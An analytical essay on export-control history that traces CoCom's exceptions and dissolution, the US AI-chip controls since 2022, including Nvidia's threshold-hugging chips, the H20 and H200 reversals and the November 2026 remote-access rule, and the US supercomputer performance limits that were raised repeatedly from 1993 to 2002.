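The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases CoCom refused in 1977, yet it was also the largest source of requests for exceptions. Computers made up well over half of the value of exceptions, and American companies dominated that market. The allies thought the United States was being hypocritical. French officials complained that members would block a competitor's sale until their own firms could make the same product. If they were right, businesses did not always push for looser controls, because they could also gain from a veto over foreign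 rivals.

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that the growth of exceptions in the 1970s weakened CoCom. They describe thousands of exceptions a year, which seems too high because the Office of Technology Assessment counted 4,423 approvals in total from 1971 to 1975. But a few approvals can matter a great deal. In one case they cite, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

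Exceptions may have helped the list survive, because an exporter who could get permission for a particular sale had less reason to campaign for deleting the entry. Local smoking rules took pressure off some state legislatures in the same way. Exceptions were also easier to reverse than deletions, since any one government could block the next request by objecting, while restoring a deleted item took the agreement of every member.

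### Know-how, Afghanistan and Toshiba

In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by Fred Bucy argued that the embargo should focus less on finished products and more on the know-how to design and manufacture them. Someone who buys a machine may be unable to copy it, but a buyer who learns how to design and manufacture it can make as many as he likes. Raanan notes that this reasoning also allowed for loosening, since officials could free some finished products whose manufacture was hard to reproduce.

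In practice the tightening got more attention. The Defense Department drew up a Military Critical Technologies List, organised around fifteen broad areas such as software, sensors and computer networks. Lind and Mastanduno point out that civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for know-how than for goods. An official can ask whether a truck is going to an army or to a farm, but the method for making trucks serves both. The Bucy report even favoured controls on computers for ordinary commercial work, on the ground that their widespread use would make Soviet society better prepared to use advanced technology.

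The allies resisted the new approach, and several governments told the Office of Technology Assessment that their laws let them control equipment but not know-how, and that nobody could separate a technology from the product. Congress nevertheless wrote the approach into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and Raanan reports that CoCom's emphasis shifted towards components, design and manufacturing in the early 1980s. An embargo on the knowledge behind a product restricts more than an embargo on the product, but the number of entries on the list can stay the same or fall.

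The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 helped supporters of tighter controls. Soviet units had invaded in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that governments had considered non-strategic. American politicians were outraged, and the United States urged its partners to restrict more personal computers, including models in ordinary commercial use. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It also applied the ban to foreign companies that used American technology. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts anyway, and the United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

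Soviet spying added to the pressure. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Defense Department later estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Advocates of stricter rules could treat each leak as proof that the embargo was too weak, although a leak can equally suggest that an embargo isn't worth keeping.

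The list had 149 items in 1976 and 124 in 1985, so these counts show no increase from this second crisis. The number may have risen and fallen in between, but most of the American tightening took forms that would not appear in an item count, such as refused licences, sanctions and controls on know-how. Raanan wrote that after each tightening the embargo "always returned to pre-crisis levels". By item count this was true after Afghanistan, but after Korea the return took until 1990.

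The best-known violation of CoCom's rules changed the penalties more than it changed the embargo list. Between 1980 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer equipment to run them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules.

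American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. Congress imposed retroactive sanctions the following year, and Japan and Norway strengthened their own laws. Meanwhile, the embargo list shrank from 124 items in 1985 to 116 by early June 1990. Because the scandal was about cheating, it gave governments much more reason to enforce existing rules than to add new ones.

### The cuts of 1990 and the end of CoCom

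CoCom made its largest cut since the 1950s after most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen. At a meeting in Paris in June 1990, members removed 30 of the list's 116 entries. That left 86, the same number as in November 1949, so the retained fraction of the Korean War expansion was zero. The match is a coincidence, since the 1990 list was full of products that did not exist in 1949. Members planned to remove eight more entries, which would leave 78 and a retained fraction of −0.04.

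The members also decided to replace the industrial list with a new "core list" covering 8,000 to 10,000 products, a reduction of more than 90%. They agreed to relax controls on Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia if those countries kept Western technology from reaching embargoed destinations and cut intelligence ties with those destinations. The Soviet Union still faced stricter review.

The United States removed only 22 of the 30 entries from its own list. It kept the other eight under control for a new purpose, to avoid helping other countries build missiles or nuclear weapons. Its allies could not block this because governments were free to set stricter controls than CoCom's.

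The members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Two years later, its former members founded the Wassenaar Arrangement with Russia and other countries. It now has 42 participants and covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. The participants agree on a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides which sales to license, and no other member can veto them. The arrangement names no target countries. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used its seat to obstruct updates to the list.

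Only parts of the embargo system survived. The duty to obtain every ally's consent disappeared, and so did the common enemy. Governments continued to keep an international list, and Evans found in 2014 that most items on national lists came from multilateral lists that had existed for decades. Legal authority also lasted. The American act of 1979 expired in 2001, but presidents kept controlling exports under an emergency-powers law until 2018, when Congress passed a replacement with no expiry date. Because Higgs cared more about authority than size, this continuity gives his theory stronger support than the item counts do.

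### Whether embargoes tend to expand

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that controls that begin as a "small yard", the Biden administration's phrase for its chip controls, will grow. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, compared national lists in 1979 and found an overall trend toward liberalisation. Part of this disagreement is about dates, because whether the embargo list had grown or shrunk by 1976 depends on the starting year. The list was larger in 1976 than in 1949 or 1958, but smaller than in 1952 or 1965. Lind and Mastanduno also concede that in the 1960s the members had settled on a narrow embargo that worked reasonably well, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth.

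Expansion has been attributed to three pressures. One is that a strong civilian economy supports a strong military, so officials who begin by restricting weapons soon find reasons to restrict computers and then the knowledge of how to make them. This fits the Korean War and the late 1970s well. But the Soviet economy was just as useful to the Soviet army in 1954 and 1958, when CoCom made two of its deepest cuts to the embargo lists. Somebody always wants wider controls because the civilian economy supports the military, so that link can't explain why controls widen at some times and not others.

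Presidents also used export controls to respond to Soviet conduct that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. In July 1978 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. It reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company eventually won the contract. At other times State Department officials wanted to ease controls to encourage arms-control agreements. Using a restriction as both reward and punishment makes it erratic and frustrates exporters, but doesn't necessarily expand it.

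Domestic politics is a more likely source of lopsided pressure. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, and Lind and Mastanduno say this encouraged officials to be cautious. Officials may have to explain to Congress why they approved a sale that later goes wrong, but they rarely have to explain why they refused a harmless one. Exporters, however, lobbied for looser controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* attributes the looser American law of 1969 to growing pressure from business and Nixon's wish for better relations with Moscow.

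All three pressures act mainly on Washington, and many of Lind and Mastanduno's examples are American controls or American attempts to extend them to allies. The United States had a longer list than CoCom throughout. Lind and Mastanduno's claim accurately describes what one powerful government keeps trying to do. It also holds for controls on know-how and jurisdiction over foreign companies, which both grew in ways that don't show up in counts of listed items. The Office of Technology Assessment was right about the shared list, because fourteen other governments could refuse to enlarge it, and they feared the Soviet Union less and were more interested in trade.

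It was less successful at forecasting. It suggested that the steady count since the 1960s might be a sign that drastic reductions were unlikely, and that CoCom would probably neither tighten much nor disappear unless something dramatic changed allied policy. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and CoCom disbanded within fifteen years. The exception for dramatic events kept the forecast from being wrong, but crises produced most of the large changes in this history, so a forecast that excludes them is useful only for the years without one.

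Lind and Mastanduno also describe a limit on expansion. As controls spread, officials have more licences to judge and allies lose more trade, so enforcement weakens and some members defect. This happened in the pipeline dispute of 1982, when an American ban that extended to Europe lasted less than a year. The limit only works if allies can refuse. In CoCom, one objection could keep an item off the shared list, whereas the United States has negotiated the chip controls since 2022 with one government at a time.

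## Closing loopholes in the chip controls since 2022

Because no ally can veto American controls on advanced chips, the US government can rewrite them whenever they fall short. This has happened in a cycle. A rule sets a limit, such as a maximum chip speed. Chip companies design products that fall just below it, or buyers get the chips through another company or country. Officials call the gap a loophole and write a new rule with a new limit. On its own, this cycle could only tighten the controls. But in 2025 and early 2026, the government also loosened them under pressure from China and from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

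### From ZTE and Huawei to whole classes of chips

The first restrictions targeted single companies. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips, so it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then promised to help it get back into business and linked the case to trade talks with China. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board.

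The restrictions on Huawei, a larger Chinese company, grew instead. In May 2019 Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. Those rules didn't cover many chips made outside the United States, so American suppliers such as Micron resumed some sales within weeks, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept making the chips Huawei designed. In May 2020 Commerce extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American tools or software to make Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies until Commerce restricted those too in August. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, one of its phone brands.

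When chip controls apply only to listed companies, an unlisted company can place the order instead. In 2022 the government began restricting chips based on their capabilities, regardless of who in China was buying them.

### How Nvidia designed around two rules

Under the rule of October 7, 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. (It handled 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same score.) Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

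Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips without reducing their computing speed. About a month after the rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | Score per mm² of chip | October 2023 rule |
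|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | 6.0 | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence | 19.4 | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | 2.9 | Free |

Slower links between chips inconvenienced Chinese developers but didn't stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, and its engineers worked hard to keep the delays between chips from slowing the training.

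The October 17, 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. To stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones, officials also added a limit on density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Below these limits was a middle band of chips that companies could sell to China after notifying the government. It covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

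Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both versions of the middle band. It performed 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points short of 2,400. Its area was 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, short of 3.2. The H20 had 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but its memory was faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a trained model answers users, the chip often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the H20's score greatly understated how useful it was for running models.

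Details of the H20 appeared in the press within about a month of the 2023 rule. The government took a year to restrict the A800 and about 17 months to restrict the H20. An exact limit lets exporters know what they may sell, as Evans pointed out about control lists, but it also lets designers build chips that fall just within it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work in China, she would control it the next day. Doing so would have made the written limit nearly worthless as guidance, but the government did not restrict the H20 until more than a year after her warning.

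"Loophole" may not be the right word for the A800, because officials had chosen to leave some chips unrestricted and Nvidia sold chips of that kind. Officials have also used the word for permissions that the government granted deliberately. In August 2025 Commerce announced that it was closing a loophole by ending an earlier administration's arrangement that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China without separate licences. By the end of the year the government had given both companies annual licences instead.

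### Ten moves since October 2022

The table covers the main American decisions about AI chips and the means of making them.

| Date | What the move answered | What it added or removed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Military use of AI chips and supercomputers in China | Licences for fast, well-connected chips and for equipment going to advanced chip factories; limits on Americans who work for those factories | Tighter |
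| October 17, 2023 | The A800 and H800; purchases through other countries | Removed the link-speed test and added density; extended licensing to more than 40 further countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tighter |
| December 2, 2024 | Stockpiling and China's progress in making its own advanced chips | Licences for high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of equipment and three types of software; 140 organisations added to the Entity List | Tighter |
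| January 13, 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Smuggling and offshore data centres | Licences worldwide, caps on chip exports to most countries, first control on the weights of AI models | Tighter on paper |
| January 15, 2025 (foundry rule) | Chips that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei | A presumption that advanced chips need a licence unless the factory can show otherwise | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The H20 | Licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speed | Tighter |
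| May 13, 2025 | Objections from industry and allies | Commerce said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser on paper |
| July–August 2025 | Trade talks with China and Nvidia's lobbying | Licences for the H20, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | The same pressures | Case-by-case review for the H200 in place of near-automatic refusal, with a 25% payment | Looser |
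| November 16, 2026 | Chinese companies renting chips abroad; smuggling through Southeast Asia | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for exports to five countries; repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

Seven of the ten moves tightened the controls, and the three that loosened them came within eight months of each other. The table leaves out three broader measures that officials introduced in 2025 and eased before the end of the year. One was the arrangement for the Korean factories, and the other two were part of trade talks. Counting these measures would add three moves in each direction.

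Some changes to the chip controls did not appear in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. Nvidia received the H20 restriction in a letter, and the public learned of it from the company's filing to investors. The public also learned from Nvidia that the government was reversing course, when the company said in July 2025 that it had been assured of licences. The AI Diffusion Rule did appear in the Federal Register in full, but it had almost no effect. Commerce abandoned it two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, though the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

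Trump announced the H200 decision in a social media post in December 2025, but the rule that followed in January covers any chip with a score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, scores about 36,000, which is too high. The seller must also have the chips tested in the United States and show that the sale won't cause a shortage there. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

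Controls on chip-making equipment went through the same cycle, except that the United States needed its allies' cooperation. The 2022 rule covered American equipment, but advanced factories also need machines from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments adopted their own restrictions in 2023 after American pressure. Chinese factories stocked up in the interval, and China's imports of chip-making equipment reached nearly $40 billion that year. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. Allies therefore kept some influence over the equipment controls, because they made machines the United States couldn't replace, but they had much less over the chip controls.

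### Why the controls loosened in 2025

The loosening came out of trade bargaining with China and had little to do with any judgement that the chips had become harmless. In April 2025 the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other, and China began to require licences for exports of rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers needed. In May the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of software for designing chips. It allowed them again in early July, after the two governments made a deal on magnets. When the United States also allowed sales of the H20 again two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this had been part of the same deal.

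The pattern repeated in the autumn. In September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which brought thousands more companies under the controls. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year. Cold War presidents also used export controls to reward and punish, but the Soviet Union supplied little that American industry needed. China could retaliate by restricting exports that American industry did need, which gave the United States a reason to bargain away its own controls.

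Money also influenced the controls. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, about 13% of its revenue, and the H20 restriction forced it to write off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to Trump and in public that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In August the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. It raised its share to 25% for the H200, collected as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The arrangement gives the government a direct financial interest in approving sales. Critics doubted that it was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

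Yet the H20's release produced almost no sales. Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, most of it before the restriction. In the quarter to October, it sold about $50 million. American policy looked looser than it had under the 2023 rule, but fewer chips were reaching China because by then Beijing was restricting them too.

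### The remote-access rule

Even at their strictest, the controls mainly covered who could receive a chip. A Chinese company couldn't buy an H100 without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy thousands and rent them to the Chinese company over the internet. The rule of November 16, 2026 addresses such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, presents the restriction as "a logical extension of existing controls".

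Anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips scoring 15,824 each, a combined score of about 32 million, which is 2.7 times the limit.

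The law firm describes several provisions that block common workarounds. Operators must count together the chips in data centres that work as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips needs a licence at that point. The exporter also can't use the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, they could face further export restrictions.

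The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they file monthly reports. The bureau can name more countries later. It has also threatened import restrictions and tougher licensing against governments that tolerate evasion, which would extend the pressure from companies to states.

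The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for almost every country but never came into operation. The new requirement is narrower, but because it is in operation, most affected companies face tighter controls than before.

Some gaps are already visible. The bureau exempts systems that recommend products and posts for online shops and social media companies, but many of the chips that run these systems could also train other models. Data centres that stay under the limit and keep their networks separate can rent to Chinese companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies a larger gap, which is that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An export rule can't easily cover chips that never leave the country. If the cycle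 continues, the next rule will probably address one of these gaps.

The bureau will judge licence applications for the data centres case by case, without a presumption of refusal. A later government could therefore loosen the control a great deal without changing its text by approving applications, as CoCom's members did by granting exceptions.

### Nvidia, Megaspeed and a divided administration

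Officials had been preparing the rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes them completing it while they faced criticism over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing some of the chips to China. The company says it complies with all export rules.

On November 13 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Three days later Commerce published the rule and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026),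 a Reuters report, adds that Commerce's delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing. Long-standing complaints about remote access explain the data-centre licence well enough without it. But the scandal may also have widened the rule, since Morrison Foerster says that people in the industry expected only some of its provisions.

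Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they spoke warmly but reached no settlement on chips. Trump had imposed or threatened technology restrictions before earlier summits, so he may have meant the rule partly as leverage, though he hadn't traded it away by early December.

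Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 at Trump's request. Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, notes that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The donation gave members of Congress from both parties another reason to distrust the administration's handling of the controls, though it doesn't show that money bought the decision.

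At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who becomes the committee's chair in January, asked why the government let Huang put national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Officials now face hearings for failing to restrict chips, after earlier complaints from Nvidia about their restrictions.

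Congress is meanwhile trying to write some limits into law. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of chip bills on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but still allow H200 sales case by case. The January rule already makes Blackwell sales unlikely, so the ban would mainly stop the president from offering the chips in a trade deal.

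Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require that within a year of its passage, exported chips have some mechanism for checking whether they had been diverted, such as location signals or inspections. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic inspections, when only surprise visits would stop an operator from moving the evidence.

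### How far the controls have grown

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This is right for most aspects of their scope. The controls now cover memory and many more kinds of equipment, apply to more countries, and bind data-centre operators and chip factories as well as exporters.

The performance limit is an exception. In early 2023 the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could buy was the H800, with a score of 15,824. In 2024 it was the H20, with 2,368, and for some months in 2025 Chinese companies could buy no new Nvidia data-centre chips. Since January 2026 the best has been the H200, which scores the same as the H800 but has full-speed links and more memory. The limit has therefore loosened, and officials may now license a better chip for China than the one they considered a loophole in 2023. The H200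 does need a licence, which the H800 didn't. The gap between what China and America can buy has also grown, because the H800 came from Nvidia's newest generation at the time and the H200 does not.

Some of the controls have worked like a ratchet, but others have been loosened. The density test, the foundry rule and the limits on memory, which officials had tightened to close gaps, all survived the loosening of 2025. Officials mostly restored permission to sell particular products to China. Product permissions are easy to trade because a president can grant or withdraw them quickly and the other side can see their value. Few governments would offer much for a change in how factories verify their customers.

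### The arguments over tightening

Supporters of tighter controls point out that training and running advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power and that China can't yet make enough good chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The bureau argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help with cyberattacks or weapons design. Supporters add that controls with loopholes are the worst kind, because they annoy trading partners while Chinese companies still get the chips.

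SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the figures include ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Large-scale diversion is therefore very likely, though the trade data can't confirm the total, which also depends on the firm's private sources.

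Supporters of tightening take this as proof that the rules need to reach further, but it could equally suggest that enforcement is the problem. Much of the smuggling was already illegal, and a wider rule gives the same inspectors more to check. The strongest reason to think the November rule will do more is the reaction to it. SemiAnalysis cites reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Reuters, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would.

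The main argument against the controls is that they strengthen the competitor they are meant to hold back. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia chips, the argument goes, they will buy Huawei's and write software for those, giving Huawei the revenue to improve. Jensen Huang told senators in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

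Nvidia gains from this argument, and China was already spending heavily to replace foreign chips before 2022. Beijing has also discouraged H20 purchases, which suggests it wants to replace foreign chips whether or not Washington allows their sale. That weakens both the claim that looser controls would keep China dependent and the hope that offering chips will win lasting concessions. The harm to other countries is harder to dismiss. Data-centre operators in Malaysia and Thailand made investments that were widely understood to be legal, and Morrison Foerster describes the US government's new statements about the legality of some earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable".

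Much of the disagreement is about timing. Controls can slow China for some years even if they also speed up its chip industry. People who expect AI to become decisive before Chinese factories catch up will favour tightening the controls, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about Huawei.

### China's objections and its own controls

China's government says that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back a competitor. In July 2026 it denounced the measures then being added to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After the November rule, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the charge, and *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) records a promise to take any necessary countermeasures. Such warnings have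 some weight, because China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States the day after the December 2024 rule. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) consider the new curbs one of the main threats to the improvement in relations.

China has also begun to restrict what it sells. On October 16, 2026, a month before the American rule, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes substantial exemptions. Technology that developers have already made public would stay free to export, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.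 Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft would require permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. American chip controls had a similar gap for four years, which let foreign customers rent restricted chips. Chinese officials may have left their gap open deliberately, since selling access earns money and keeps the model itself in China. Renting out a chip, by contrast, gives the customer most of what the control was supposed to deny.

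## Numerical thresholds that technology overtakes

Nvidia got around the American chip limits by designing products just below them. A limit can also fail in the opposite way, when ordinary products improve until they exceed a number that officials chose for exceptional machines. How soon this happens depends on how far the limit is above ordinary products and how fast they improve:

years until ordinary products reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ their present performance)

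If a limit is eight times the speed of a good office computer, and office computers double in speed every 18 months, they will reach the limit after three doublings, or 4.5 years.

At first such a limit affects only a few makers of specialised machines. Later it affects the many more companies that sell ordinary products and have more customers to lose. The licensing office gets more applications, most of them for harmless sales. The rule also protects less, because buyers can get a comparable machine from a reseller or another country. These changes create pressure to raise the limit. Limits on the length of encryption keys came under the same pressure, but the supercomputer limits are a clearer example because the US government raised them so often.

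### Supercomputer limits from 1993 to 2002

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only countries that made supercomputers, agreed to control sales to the rest of the world. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, writes that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large and rare and needed years of support from their maker.

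By the early 1990s, officials measured computers by their maximum speed on paper, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A machine with eight processors scored about seven times as high as a machine with one, even if its memory and internal connections could not keep all eight busy.

The limit was 195 MTOPS at the start of 1993, and engineers' desktop workstations had already reached it. Workstation manufacturers had lobbied hard during the 1992 election campaign, and in September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the limit to 2,000. Japan protested that the Americans had acted alone and raised its limit only to 1,500. The United States lowered its limit to 1,500 in February 1994, after its arms control agency objected to 2,000.

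From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Sales to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and military buyers there faced a lower limit than civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The table shows the limits above which sales needed a licence. It is based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) and reports by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

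| Announced | Before the tiers | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early 1993 | 195 | | | |
| September 1993 | 2,000 | | | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | | | |
| October 1995 | | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
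| January 2002 | | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions to the export control threshold since 1993, which raised it nearly a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000. That is 9.9 doublings in about 100 months, or one every ten months on average.

Computers did not improve that quickly. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers performed about 60 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 7.2 trillion in November 2001, doubling every 14 to 15 months. The limit rose faster almost entirely because of the first revision, when the government caught up with workstations that had already passed it. From February 1994, when it stood at 1,500 MTOPS, the limit doubled every 13 to 14 months, close to the pace of the technology.

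But the rise was very uneven. The tier 3 limits stayed the same from January 1996 to July 1999, and then the civilian limit rose 27-fold in two and a half years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that by October 1999 a single Motorola G4 chip, of the kind Apple put in its desktop computers, scored 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers. The later increases more than caught up with the market. New desktop computers in 2001 scored between 2,000 and 6,000, so the limit of 190,000 was at least 30 times higher than any of their scores.

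### What the government gave up by raising the limit

Raising a limit because machines have become common doesn't make them harmless. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer with a score of 958 MTOPS.

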